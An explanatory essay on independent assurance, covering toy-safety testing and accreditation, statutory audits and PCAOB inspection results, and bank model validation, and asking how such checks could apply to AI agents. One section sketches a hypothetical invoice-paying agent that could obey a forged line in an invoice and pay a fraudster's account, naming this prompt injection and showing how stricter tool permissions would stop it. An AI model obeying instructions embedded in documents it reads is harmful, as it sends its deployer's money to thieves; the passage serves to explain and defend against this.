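# Independent Assurance in Finance, Payments, Building Control and Transport, and Its Use for AI Agents

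## What independent assurance is, and what an AI agent is

In independent assurance, someone other than a system's maker, operator or buyer checks whether the system meets stated criteria and reaches a conclusion that third parties can rely on. Auditors provide it for company accounts, and laboratories for toys. The British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation wrote in *The need for effective AI assurance* (2021) that assurance began in the accounting profession and spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management.

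AI agents are a newer candidate for independent assurance. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by choosing and taking actions through software tools. It can answer a customer, change a database or pay a bill, often without a person approving each step.

### Three parties

The basic arrangement involves three parties. Accountants have defined them most carefully, in *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) standard for assurance on anything other than past financial information. One party is responsible for the thing being checked. The assessor gathers evidence about it and states a conclusion. The intended users, such as lenders, customers or a regulator, then rely on that conclusion to make decisions.

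The assessor can never be the party being checked or one of the intended users. The party being checked can be one of the users, though normally not the only one. It can also hire the assessor and agree the terms of the work, and very often does.

Engineers and regulators have a parallel vocabulary, set out in *Conformity assessment* (2020), which the two main international standards bodies, ISO and IEC, publish jointly. A manufacturer that tests its own toys performs a first-party check. A retailer that tests toys before stocking them performs a second-party check, because it has a user's interest in the result. A third-party check is done by somebody who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the result. An outside consultant who runs an internal audit on a firm's behalf and under its control is still doing a first-party check, because control matters more than who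 employs the consultant. ISO and IEC count regulators that enforce consumer protection law among the bodies representing users, so those regulators' checks are second-party.

The same vocabulary distinguishes independence (freedom from another's control or authority) from impartiality (objectivity about the outcome). A laboratory can be independent in that narrow sense and still favour a client that brings in half its income. Accountants use "independence" more broadly. The ethics code behind ISAE 3000 requires independence of mind and in appearance, and lists five threats to an auditor's conduct: self-interest, reviewing one's own work, advocacy for the client, familiarity and intimidation. The broader sense is more useful because most of the pressure on assessors comes from fees and long acquaintance, and very little from direct orders.

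### The chain behind a toy car

Take a painted wooden toy car on sale in the United States. The criteria come from federal law and from a private standards body. The rules listed in CPSC's *FAQs Certification and Third Party Testing* include a ban on lead-containing paint, a ban on small parts in toys for children under three, and the toy safety standard ASTM F963. (The CPSC is the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal regulator.)

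According to CPSC's *Third Party Testing*, nearly all children's products must be tested by an outside laboratory that the regulator has accepted, so the manufacturer's own tests of the car are not enough. To be accepted, the laboratory needs accreditation, which is formal recognition that an assessor is competent and impartial. CPSC's *Lab Accreditation* gives the standard for this as ISO/IEC 17025, which covers testing and calibration laboratories.

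Accreditation bodies check the assessors themselves. A2LA, an American body, accredits laboratories for toy testing and must itself meet another standard, ISO/IEC 17011. ANAB, also American, runs a similar programme, described in its *US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC)*. Britain has only one such body, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS). The Department for Business and Trade's guidance, *Accreditation*, describes its work as "checking the checkers". UKAS is a not-for-profit organisation and gets most of its income from fees paid by the assessors it accredits.

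Accreditation bodies evaluate one another; no higher body accredits them. Until the end of 2025, two international associations ran this peer evaluation, one for laboratories and one for certifiers. A single organisation replaced both on 1 January 2026, as announced in IAF's *Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated Launch Unifies International Accreditation Organisations* (2026). Governments also monitor accreditation bodies. British law, for instance, requires ministers to monitor UKAS at regular intervals.

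Other standards in the ISO/IEC 17000 series set requirements for other kinds of assessor, as ISO/IEC 17025 does for laboratories. ISO/IEC 17020 covers inspection bodies, 17021-1 covers bodies that certify management systems, 17065 covers those that certify products, and 17024 covers those that certify people. ISO/IEC 17067 explains how to design a product certification scheme, which is the set of rules for what gets checked, against which requirements and by what method. ISO/IEC 17000 defines the terms used in the series.

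The toy car example also shows how much of the process is left to the manufacturer. Laboratories are private businesses, and CPSC's *Selecting a Third Party Laboratory* advises small firms to get two or three estimates before choosing one. A manufacturer may even own the laboratory, provided a "firewall" and extra requirements protect the testers from undue influence. The manufacturer or importer then issues the Children's Product Certificate, based on the laboratory's passing results. ISO/IEC would call this certificate a declaration, the term for a first party's statement about its own product. It does not mean that an outside body has vouched for the whole car.

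### Six words that people confuse

The table separates the main terms. The first five follow the ISO/IEC definitions; the last is a matter of public law.

| Term | What it is | For the toy car |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Finding one or more characteristics by a set procedure | A laboratory measures the lead in the paint |
| Inspection | Examining the thing and judging whether it conforms, sometimes against general requirements that call for professional judgement | An inspector looks over a finished batch for loose wheels |
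| Audit | Gathering information and evaluating objectively how far requirements fixed in advance are met | An auditor goes through the factory's records of paint batches |
| Certification | An assessor's written statement that a product, system, process or person meets a standard | A certifier states that the factory's quality management meets ISO 9001 |
| Accreditation | Recognition, from above, that an assessor is competent and impartial for named activities | An accreditation body recognises the laboratory for lead tests |
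| Licensing | A public authority's permission to do what the law otherwise forbids | The car needs none; the regulator's acceptance of the laboratory comes closest |

Certification and accreditation are both limited in scope. An ISO 9001 certificate covers how a factory manages quality, so a certified factory can still produce a defective car. Accreditation covers only listed activities. UKAS's *Accreditation vs Certification* gives the example of a laboratory accredited to test saliva swabs for COVID-19 antigens, which may not be accredited for other samples or other antigens. Certifiers can also trade without accreditation, and the Department for Business and Trade reports that British certification bodies are worried by the growing number of firms that do. Selling an unaccredited certificate is not in itself an offence, though falsely claiming to be accredited may be.

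"Audit" causes the most confusion in AI. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation found people using the word for two different activities. One is a review of an organisation's compliance, as in accounting. The other is a "bias audit", in which researchers feed inputs to a system and compare the outputs, for example by submitting two equivalent CVs under different names. By the ISO/IEC definitions, a bias audit is closer to a test. It may provide excellent evidence about one behaviour of the system without showing how the firm runs it.

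### How sure the assessor is

An assessor can check a claim somebody else has made, such as a firm's statement that it complied with a law, or can measure the subject directly and report the result. Under ISAE 3000, either kind of work can provide one of two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, the higher of the two, the assessor reduces the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. For limited assurance, the assessor does less work and accepts a greater risk.

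The wording of the conclusion depends on the level of assurance. A reasonable assurance report gives a positive opinion: "In our opinion, the entity has complied, in all material respects, with XYZ law." A limited assurance report uses a double negative, saying that in the work done, "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material breach of the law. Limited assurance can range from just enough to be likely to raise users' confidence by a clearly more than trivial amount to just short of reasonable assurance. Because this range is wide, limited assurance reports normally describe the procedures in more detail, which readers need to judge how thorough the work was.

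The IAASB break the risk of a wrong conclusion into three components. Inherent risk is the chance of a serious error arising in the first place. Control risk is the chance that the firm's own controls fail to catch it. Detection risk is the chance that the assessor misses it too, and this is the only component that the assessor directly influences. Auditing textbooks often write the relation as a product:

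risk of a wrong conclusion = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

With invented figures of 40%, 50% and 10%, the result is 2%. If the assessor does less work and detection risk rises from 10% to 30%, the result rises to 6%. Assessors do not use such numbers in real engagements, and the IAASB treats the assessment as a matter of professional judgement. But the formula shows why an assessor must test a firm with poor controls more thoroughly to reach the same level of assurance.

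Neither level of assurance is a guarantee. Assessors test samples, use judgement in collecting and weighing evidence, and rely on much evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. A finding that controls worked last year does not show that they will work next year, because conditions change and compliance can slip. According to ISO/IEC, a statement of conformity does not by itself provide any contractual or legal guarantee.

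ISAE 3000 also excludes consulting and "agreed-upon procedures" reports, which give no assurance. In an agreed-upon procedures report, a practitioner carries out tests chosen with the client and reports the factual findings without drawing a conclusion. Under the standard, criteria that are unsuitable for a reasonable assurance engagement are also unsuitable for a limited one, which gives a lower level of assurance.

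### An AI agent paying an invoice

Suppose the toy maker has changed its paint supplier and asks an AI agent to pay the new supplier's first invoice, for $4,800. The agent has five parts, and an ordinary program connects them.

The model is a large language model, a trained network that takes in and generates text. An AI developer made it, and the toy maker rents access to it. The instructions are a page of plain English from the finance department: match each invoice to a purchase order, pay by the due date, and refer doubtful cases to the finance manager. The tools are software functions that read the accounts mailbox, search purchase orders, look up supplier records, send messages and submit payments to the bank. The permissions limit how the agent may use those tools. It may pay up to $5,000 without approval, and it may read but not alter suppliers' bank details. The memory is a file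 of notes from earlier tasks. One note records that paint suppliers bill for freight separately.

The connecting program first sends the model the instructions, the list of tools, the relevant notes and the task. The model's first output is a request to open the mailbox. The program checks that the permissions allow this, runs the tool and adds the text of the invoice to the model's next input. The model then requests the purchase order, which is for $4,650. The note about freight explains the $150 difference. Next, the model requests the supplier's record, which lists a different bank account from the one on the invoice. The invoice includes a line asking customers to use the new account from now on.

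What happens next depends on the model's output and the agent's permissions. The model may generate a message to the finance manager, who telephones the supplier, or it may generate a payment to the new account. If the payment tool accepts only accounts on the supplier record, the payment fails. If the tool checks only the amount, the payment goes through because $4,800 is under the limit. If the invoice is forged, the toy maker has then paid a thief, which the stricter check would have prevented with the same model and instructions. The agent may also save a note that the supplier has a new account and use it for next month's payment.

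Older invoice software follows a sequence that a programmer wrote in advance, whereas the model generated this one step by step from the text it was given. The finance department's instructions and the stranger's invoice both reach the model as text, so the model may follow a line in a document as a command. Security researchers call the deliberate use of this weakness prompt injection.

Responsibility for the parts is also divided. The developer is responsible for the model, while the toy maker, as deployer (the firm that puts the agent to work), sets the instructions and permissions. A software vendor may have supplied the tools, and the memory builds up as the agent is used.

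### Questions to put to every case

The same questions apply to a set of accounts, a tower block or this agent.

- **What is checked?** It could be the model alone, the assembled agent, or the organisation that runs it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose audits of the companies that build the most capable models and leave aside firms that only deploy them. The toy maker's payment limit would fall outside such an audit.
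- **Against what?** Lead in paint has a legal limit and a test method. "Pays invoices safely" has neither until somebody writes them. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI, addresses the organisation and sets no pass mark for a payment.
- **By whom?** The assessor may be a private firm, a public inspector or the maker's own staff acting for a regulator, and each has different access to the evidence.
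- **Who pays?** Usually the party under check does, and it often chooses the assessor as well.
- **Who checks the assessor?** Laboratories have accreditation bodies, and auditors of listed companies have a public board. Some assessors have nobody.
- **What happens after a change or a failure?** An ISO/IEC certifier can suspend or withdraw its statement when a product no longer meets the requirements. Changes are harder, because someone has to notice them. When the toy maker switches paint supplier, CPSC's *Material Change Testing* asks for a new test of the paint alone and a new certificate, since the wood and the wheels are as they were. A new model in the agent bears on every step from the mailbox to the bank, and the developer may supply it without the toy maker asking. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks.

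## Company accounts: private auditors inspected by a public board

A statutory audit is a legally required check of a company's accounts. In the United States, companies with publicly traded shares must have one every year, and each company hires and pays a private accounting firm to do it. A public body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), inspects some of the firm's audits and reports how many had serious deficiencies.

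### From the ledger to the opinion

Suppose the toy maker has grown and listed its shares in New York. Its managers prepare the accounts, and its chief executive and finance chief certify them. Every line in the accounts contains several claims, which auditors call assertions. A line showing receivables of $30 million implies that the customers exist, they owe the money, the list is complete and most of them will pay. The auditor needs separate evidence for each claim, because a customer who exists and owes the money may still be unable to pay.

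The auditor begins by working out where a serious error is most likely. US auditing standards require the auditor to presume that revenue carries a risk of fraud, because managers under pressure to hit a target can record sales early or invent them. At the toy maker, the riskiest month is December, when it ships large orders that retailers may later return.

The auditor also decides how large an error has to be to matter. An error is material if a reasonable investor would probably take it into account. Auditors often start from a rule of thumb such as 5% of pre-tax profit, so if the toy maker earned $40 million before tax, the threshold would be $2 million. The threshold for a single account is lower, say $1.5 million for receivables, because several smaller errors can add up. An error below the threshold can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit.

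The auditor next examines the internal controls, which are the company's own routines for preventing and catching errors. Suppose a finance manager compares shipping records with invoices each month and signs a form. The signature proves little, so the auditor has to find out what the manager looks for, what she does about mismatches, and whether the shipping report she reads is accurate. At most large listed companies the auditor also gives a separate opinion on whether the controls over financial reporting work.

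Good controls let the auditor examine fewer transactions. Software can scan a whole ledger for odd entries, but proving that a sale happened takes outside evidence, such as a customer's reply to a letter from the auditor, and auditors collect that for a sample. One method is to pick 60 dollars at random from the $30 million and trace each to its invoice, so that large invoices are more likely to come up. Suppose invoices worth $1.5 million, or 5% of the total, are fictitious. The chance that all 60 dollars fall on genuine invoices is

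0.95^60 ≈ 0.046

or a little under 5%. If the controls have tested well, the auditor might accept a 15% chance of missing the error, and then 37 dollars are enough. This chance is the detection risk in the audit risk formula. The arithmetic assumes that the auditor will recognise a fictitious invoice on reaching it, which a good forgery can prevent.

Finally, the auditor adds up the errors it found, asks the company to correct them and gives an opinion. An unqualified or "clean" opinion states that the accounts present the company's position fairly in all material respects. A qualified opinion states that they do so except for some item. An adverse opinion states that the accounts are not fair, and a disclaimer means the auditor could not get enough evidence to give an opinion.

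### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, audited Enron, an energy trading company in Houston. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron was using partnerships, some run by its own finance chief, to keep debts and losses out of its accounts. Carl Bass, a partner in the Andersen group that advised on hard accounting questions, objected to some of Enron's methods. Enron complained about him, and Andersen took him off the account. In November 2001 Enron cut nearly $600 million from the profit it had reported since 1997, and it filed for bankruptcy the next month.

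At the time, the large audit firms reviewed one another's work. Deloitte's last review of Andersen, around the time of Enron's collapse, was favourable. A jury convicted Andersen in 2002 of obstructing justice by shredding Enron papers. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in July 2002, bars auditors from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, valuations, internal audit, financial information system design and several other services. Most tax work remains legal if the client's audit committee, a group of independent directors, approves it in advance. That committee now also appoints the auditor, sets its pay and oversees its work, so the managers who prepare the accounts no longer choose who checks them. The lead audit partner and the reviewing partner must be replaced after five years,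 but the firm may stay indefinitely. The company still pays the auditor, and researchers have tested the effects of this arrangement in a field experiment with pollution auditors in India.

Sarbanes-Oxley also ended the large firms' self-regulation by creating the PCAOB, which some proposals for auditing AI developers take as a model. The board registers firms that audit listed companies, sets auditing standards, inspects the firms and disciplines them. Fees on listed companies and broker-dealers fund the board. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal securities regulator, appoints its members and approves its budget. *PCAOB finally publishes first audit inspection reports of Canadian accounting firms* (Ellis, 2026) describes one of the board's smaller cases, in which De Visser Gray, a Vancouver firm, paid a $60,000 penalty for repeatedly using Canadian audit programmes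 for American audits.

Even audit firms that take independence rules seriously have to keep checking that their staff follow them. Over one 12-month period EY, one of the four largest firms, found 105 possible breaches involving 62 clients, or about 4% of its listed-company audits, according to PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026). Seventy-three were investments in audit clients, and 36 of those involved a member of the audit team. EY concluded that none of the breaches had impaired its objectivity in audits where it was the lead auditor. PCAOB's inspectors found no further breaches and did not examine why the reported ones had happened.

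### Wirecard and what an audit promises

Wirecard, a German payments company, was outside the PCAOB's jurisdiction, but its auditor, EY's German firm, made a similar promise of reasonable assurance. EY gave Wirecard's accounts clean opinions for years. In June 2020 it refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in trustee accounts in the Philippines. The two banks named in the paperwork said the documents were false. Wirecard then admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency.

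The *Financial Times* had been questioning Wirecard's accounts since 2015. After the company collapsed, the newspaper reported that EY had for several years relied on documents from Wirecard and a trustee, without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the cash. EY said that several parties had carried out an elaborate fraud to deceive investors and auditors. Both accounts can be true. Collusion can defeat a competent audit because the forged evidence appears to come from an independent source, but asking the bank directly is one of the oldest audit procedures and is meant to catch this kind of forgery. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

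Cases like this sustain what accountants call the expectation gap. Auditors promise reasonable assurance that the accounts contain no material misstatement, whether from error or fraud, but many investors take a clean opinion to mean that the company is honest and financially sound. A badly run company can have accurate accounts, and a theft of $100,000 may be far below the materiality threshold. *Occupational Fraud 2024*, from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, found that external audits first detected 3% of the frauds it studied, while tips detected 43%. Most of those cases were thefts from employers, so the 3% figure is a poor guide to how well auditors detect false accounts, but it is a good reason not to rely on the annual audit to expose dishonest staff.

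Auditors cause some of the gap themselves. The PCAOB found that in six of 59 audits, EY told the audit committee in writing that it had identified no "significant deficiencies" in the client's controls. When auditors audit controls, they look for material weaknesses, which are more serious, and their work gives no assurance that lesser deficiencies are absent.

### How inspectors choose and judge an audit

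The PCAOB inspects firms every year if they audit at least 100 listed companies, and at least once every three years if they audit fewer. As National Law Review's *What Directors Should be Asking About the Audit and the Auditors Now* explains, inspectors review both the firm as a whole, including its leadership, training and pay, and the files of individual audits.

In 2025 inspectors reviewed 64 audits at EY. They chose 48 because of risk and 12 at random, and a "target team" looking at particular topics chose the other four. They read only some areas of each file, usually the difficult ones. Because most of the audits were chosen for risk, the share found faulty does not estimate the share across the firm. The random selections could provide an estimate, but there are too few. None of the 12 was among the faulty audits, but if one in ten of all EY's audits were faulty, a random sample of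 12 would still contain no faulty ones 28% of the time.

The serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. A Part I.A deficiency means that, in the inspectors' view, the auditor had not obtained enough appropriate evidence for its opinion when it signed. The three EY audits in Part I.A of the 2025 report show what this looks like:

- At a financial company, EY tested a control over the valuation of insurance liabilities without evaluating how the reviewer found and judged discrepancies in the data. It also relied on schedules from the company without checking their accuracy.
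- At a consumer goods or services company, EY had identified a fraud risk in revenue. It did not evaluate how staff judged whether the budgets behind customer sales incentives were reasonable.
- At a technology company, management said that it would keep certain foreign profits abroad indefinitely, which meant that it recorded no deferred tax on them. EY asked management about the plans and did no further work to evaluate the evidence for them.

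None of this shows that the accounts were wrong. Inspectors see the auditor's files and the company's public filings, but they cannot question the company's managers or examine its books. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents the audit profession, stresses that only one of 312 audits inspected in 2025 led to a restatement, meaning a correction of accounts already published. This is only partly reassuring, because somebody has to find an error before accounts are restated, and errors are harder to find when the audit file contains too little evidence. At EY, the previous year's inspection led one client to restate its accounts and two clients to revise their reports on their own controls.

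### The results from 2023 to 2025

The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the value of the American stock market. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives three years of results for these firms and the next two, BDO and Grant Thornton. The table shows the number of audits with a Part I.A deficiency out of the total inspected.

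| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | **26%** | **20%** | **8%** |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

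EY's rate fell the most among the Big Four in the latest year, from 28.1% to 4.7%, a drop of 23.4 percentage points. If nothing had changed, the typical random difference (the standard error) between two groups of 64 would be about 6.5 points. The drop is 3.6 times that, and luck alone would produce a fall this large about once in 6,000 tries.

That calculation rules out only luck. It treats the audits as random draws from similar pools, which they are not, so an easier set of files could also have produced the fall. The outward mix of files barely changed, though, with the same numbers of risk-based, random and target-team selections in both years. Inspectors reviewed revenue in 44 EY audits in 2024 and found deficiencies in nine. In 2025 they reviewed it in 42 and found deficiencies in one. Either EY's work on revenue had become much better, or inspectors judged it more leniently, or they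 happened to open easier files.

### Better audits or softer inspection

The board changed while these results were in preparation. Its chair, Erica Williams, left in July 2025, apparently at the request of the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Ellis. The House of Representatives had passed a bill that year that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed the provision. In January 2026 the SEC (2026) named a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at EY, and three other new members. Only one member of the old board stayed. The board's 2026 budget fell 9.4% to $362.1 million, according to Ho (2026) in *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending*. Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB Slashes 2026 Budget, Board Member Salaries in Historic Move* reported that staff numbers were expected to fall from 864 to 817 over the year. Atkins (2026), in *Statement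 On PCAOB 2026 Budget*, called the smaller budget a first step in refocusing the board on its core mission.

George Kramer, a lawyer who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, gave reasons to doubt the results in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). He calculated that the Big Four's rate for 2025 would have been 14% or 17%, depending on the starting year, if the earlier trend had continued, but it was 8%. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain the smaller improvement in 2024, but none for the larger one in 2025. The dates of the reports also puzzled him. All four reports on the 2024 inspections had the same date, while those on the 2025 inspections were dated 21 May 2026 for Deloitte and KPMG, 12 June for PwC and 22 July for EY.

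A firm receives its report in draft and has 30 days to challenge the findings with the PCAOB. After the board approves the final version, the firm can also ask the SEC to review it. Kramer suspects that one or more firms challenged their drafts and persuaded the board to remove findings. He considers an SEC review less likely, because the board normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC considers a challenge, and none appeared. He admits that this is speculation based on other speculation, which he cannot check because the process is confidential by law.

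The firms give a different explanation. EY credits a $1 billion programme in technology and staff for its improvement. Its assurance technology chief told CFO Dive that the firm had standardised its audits, cut unnecessary steps and concentrated on the main risks, and that its generative AI tools arrived too late to affect the 2025 results. Deficiency rates had also begun to fall under the previous, stricter board, which took credit for pressing the firms to improve. Thomson Reuters' *Audit Deficiency Rate Drops in 2024 in Sign of Improvement* lists changes firms had made by then, including more training for junior staff and closer supervision. Some firms also argued privately that the rise in deficiencies after the pandemic came partly from inspectors citing minor errors they would once have let pass, according to caalley's *Audit firms anticipate lighter US inspection regime* (2026), which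 relays a *Financial Times* report.

The best evidence against Kramer's theory is timing. In October 2025, four months before the new chair took office, EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) forecast a rate below 10%. The inspections were complete, and EY based the forecast on inspectors' written comments. A rate below 10% meant at most six of the 64 audits, and the published number was three. EY's total fell by 15 audits, so if its forecast was honest, later intervention by the board or the SEC can explain at most three of those.

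The forecast cannot show that the inspectors were as strict in 2025 as in 2024. They worked for an agency that Congress had nearly abolished and that had no permanent chair for part of the year. Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported faults in 66% of the brokerage audits that the PCAOB inspected in 2025, down from more than 75%, which does not suggest a general collapse in inspection standards. But inspectors could have been strict with small firms while favouring the largest ones. The results of BDO and Grant Thornton also improved, which could equally be due to better auditing or softer inspection.

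Based on the public evidence, late deletion of findings probably doesn't explain most of EY's fall, but it remains unclear whether auditors did better work or inspectors became more lenient. Audit committees could help answer this by asking firms for the draft findings, as Kramer urges, since nothing stops firms from sharing them with clients. Having a second team re-inspect a sample of the 2024 and 2025 files under one set of instructions would settle much more.

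### Does inspection improve audits?

Deficiency rates are a weak measure of this because they depend on the inspectors as well as the auditors, so researchers have looked for effects elsewhere.

Some foreign governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors on their territory, even when those auditors' clients had listed shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. The auditors open to inspection reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls and issued more warnings that a client might not survive. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulated earnings. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2017) found that auditors whose inspections had turned up more deficiencies later issued more adverse opinions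 on the controls of clients whose accounts contained misstatements. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to earnings news after the inspection regime began to cover a company's auditor, which is consistent with investors trusting the reported earnings more.

These studies infer audit quality from indirect signs, and countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways from those that admit them. Still, the studies use different methods, and all suggest that inspection has a real benefit. The regime they examine opened individual audit files and could impose penalties, so they offer little guidance on how much of the benefit would remain under a milder regime.

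The PCAOB now plans to concentrate on each firm's system of quality control, which covers its governance, culture and monitoring. It would review individual audits to validate its conclusions about the system, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*. This is arguably reasonable, since a flaw in a firm's training can spoil hundreds of audits that inspectors never review. But by law, deficiencies in individual audits go straight into the public report, while criticisms of quality control stay secret unless the firm fails to fix them within 12 months. Publication can take far longer than that. The PCAOB published its criticisms of EY from the 2020 inspections only in March 2025 (Ho, 2025, *PCAOB Criticizes EY for Quality Control Issues Third Time in a Row*). Unless the publication rules also change, investors may learn less about the auditors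 from the new inspections than from the old ones.

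## Bank models: validation inside the firm, under supervision

Banks use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, how much capital to hold and which payments look like money laundering. A bad model can repeat the same mistake across thousands of loans before anyone notices, so banks have each model checked by staff who did not build it. They call this validation. Internal auditors review how well the validation works, and government examiners can inspect the work of both groups. Nobody publishes an opinion on the model like the one an auditor publishes on a listed company's accounts.

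The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, defines a model fairly narrowly, as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules not based on such theory. Model risk is the chance of financial harm from decisions based on a model's output. Even a sound model can cause such harm if a bank misuses it, for instance by pricing mortgages with a score built for credit cards.

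### A credit-scoring model

Suppose a bank makes personal loans of up to $20,000 and wants to estimate each applicant's chance of default within a year. Its developers take 100,000 past loans and fit a logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each fact about the applicant and converts the total, z, into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

One applicant starts from a baseline of −3.2. She has used most of her card limits (+0.9), missed a payment last year (+0.6) and held the same job for ten years (−0.7). Her total is −2.4, which gives a default probability of 8.3%. The bank's cut-off is 6%, so it turns her down.

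The developers made dozens of choices to produce that number, and people are poor at spotting flaws in their own choices. The lending department also wants the model in use soon. Bank regulators therefore look for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people with the expertise to find faults, enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get the faults fixed. Without that standing, the head of lending could ignore the validator's findings.

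### The three parts of validation

Validators first examine **conceptual soundness**, which covers the model's design, assumptions and data. Here they would ask whether the 100,000 loans came from years of low unemployment, and whether an applicant's address is acting as a proxy for race, which US law forbids lenders to consider. They would also notice that the data include only people the bank approved. Nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have repaid, so the model is least reliable for people like them. For a more complicated model, validators may rely less on theory and more on comparing it with a simpler one.

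**Outcomes analysis** compares the estimates with what happened. Suppose the model gave 5,000 borrowers an average default probability of 4%. The bank should expect about 200 defaults, and it gets 260. If the defaults were independent, the standard error would be

√(5,000 × 0.04 × 0.96) ≈ 14

so the excess of 60 is more than four standard errors, far too large to put down to luck. Defaults are not really independent, because a recession hits many borrowers at once, and the validators would have to work out whether the model or the economy was at fault.

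They would also test how well the model ranks borrowers by measuring how often it gives a randomly chosen defaulter a higher risk than a randomly chosen good payer. Guessing would score 50%. A model can rank borrowers well and still set every probability too low, in which case the bank can keep the ranking and recalibrate the probabilities.

Defaults take months to appear, so **ongoing monitoring** also tracks changes in the applicants themselves. One common measure is the population stability index, which compares the share of applicants in each score band now (a) with the share when the bank built the model (b):

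index = sum over the bands of (a − b) × ln(a / b)

Suppose the high, middle and low-risk bands held 20%, 50% and 30% of applicants at the start and now hold 35%, 45% and 20%. The index is 0.13. By a common rule of thumb, a value above 0.1 is worth checking and one above 0.25 is a serious shift. The index shows that the model is now scoring a different mix of applicants, but not whether its estimates have become wrong.

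Banks normally validate a model before first using it. If a bank needs a model urgently, the regulators accept that it may use it before validation, provided it tells users about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as a cap on how many loans it may decide with the model.

### Independent of the developers, employed by the bank

Banks usually describe this arrangement as three lines of responsibility. The business that builds and uses the model is the first line and owns the risk. The validators belong to the second line, the risk management department, which normally reports to a chief risk officer. Internal audit is the third line and reports to the board's audit committee. Internal auditors check whether the bank's practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. They look for unvalidated models in use, for instance, but do not repeat the validation itself.

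Examiners from supervisors outside the bank can demand the validation reports and order the bank to correct unsafe practices. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, and the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the states divide up the rest.

Under the ISO/IEC definitions, validation by bank staff is a first-party check because the bank controls the people who do it. Unlike an outside auditor's opinion, a validator's report stays inside the bank, and the examiners' findings are also confidential, so depositors and investors cannot rely on either. Bank validators can read the code, rerun the model on the original data and question the developers all year, which few outside auditors can do. Validators have no audit fee to lose, but the bank's managers decide their pay and promotion.

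Internal validation failed at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank's Chief Investment Office held huge positions in credit derivatives and wanted a new model to estimate how much it could lose on a bad day. The bank's model reviewers approved the model in January, while the office pressed them to hurry. They were separate from the developer on the organisation chart, but they lacked the standing, or the will, to make the office wait. The model ran on spreadsheets that staff updated by copying and pasting, and one formula divided by the sum of two numbers when the developer had meant to use their average. The office's reported risk fell by about half when the new model came in. The positions went on to lose more than $6 billion. JPMorgan's own investigation faulted the review, and a Senate subcommittee found that the OCC had failed to look into repeated breaches of the office's risk limits.

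### The guidance of April 2026

From 2011 the main American guidance on bank models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC wrote together and the FDIC adopted in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve issued as SR 26-2 and the OCC as Bulletin 2026-13. They also withdrew a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) lists two other withdrawn documents, the OCC's model risk handbook for examiners and its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

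The new guidance keeps the three parts of validation but is looser. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with many complex models may also need it. Under SR 11-7, the people validating a model were generally expected to have no responsibility for building or using it. The agencies now put the rigour of the review ahead of the bank's organisational structure, but they still want reviewers to be independent enough to stay objective.

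The guidance is also not binding. The agencies say that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", but a footnote preserves their power to act against legal violations and "unsafe or unsound practices" that result from poor management of models. The scope of that power depends on what counts as unsafe or unsound. The OCC and FDIC adopted a formal definition in September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updates To Interagency Third-Party Risk Management Guidance*.

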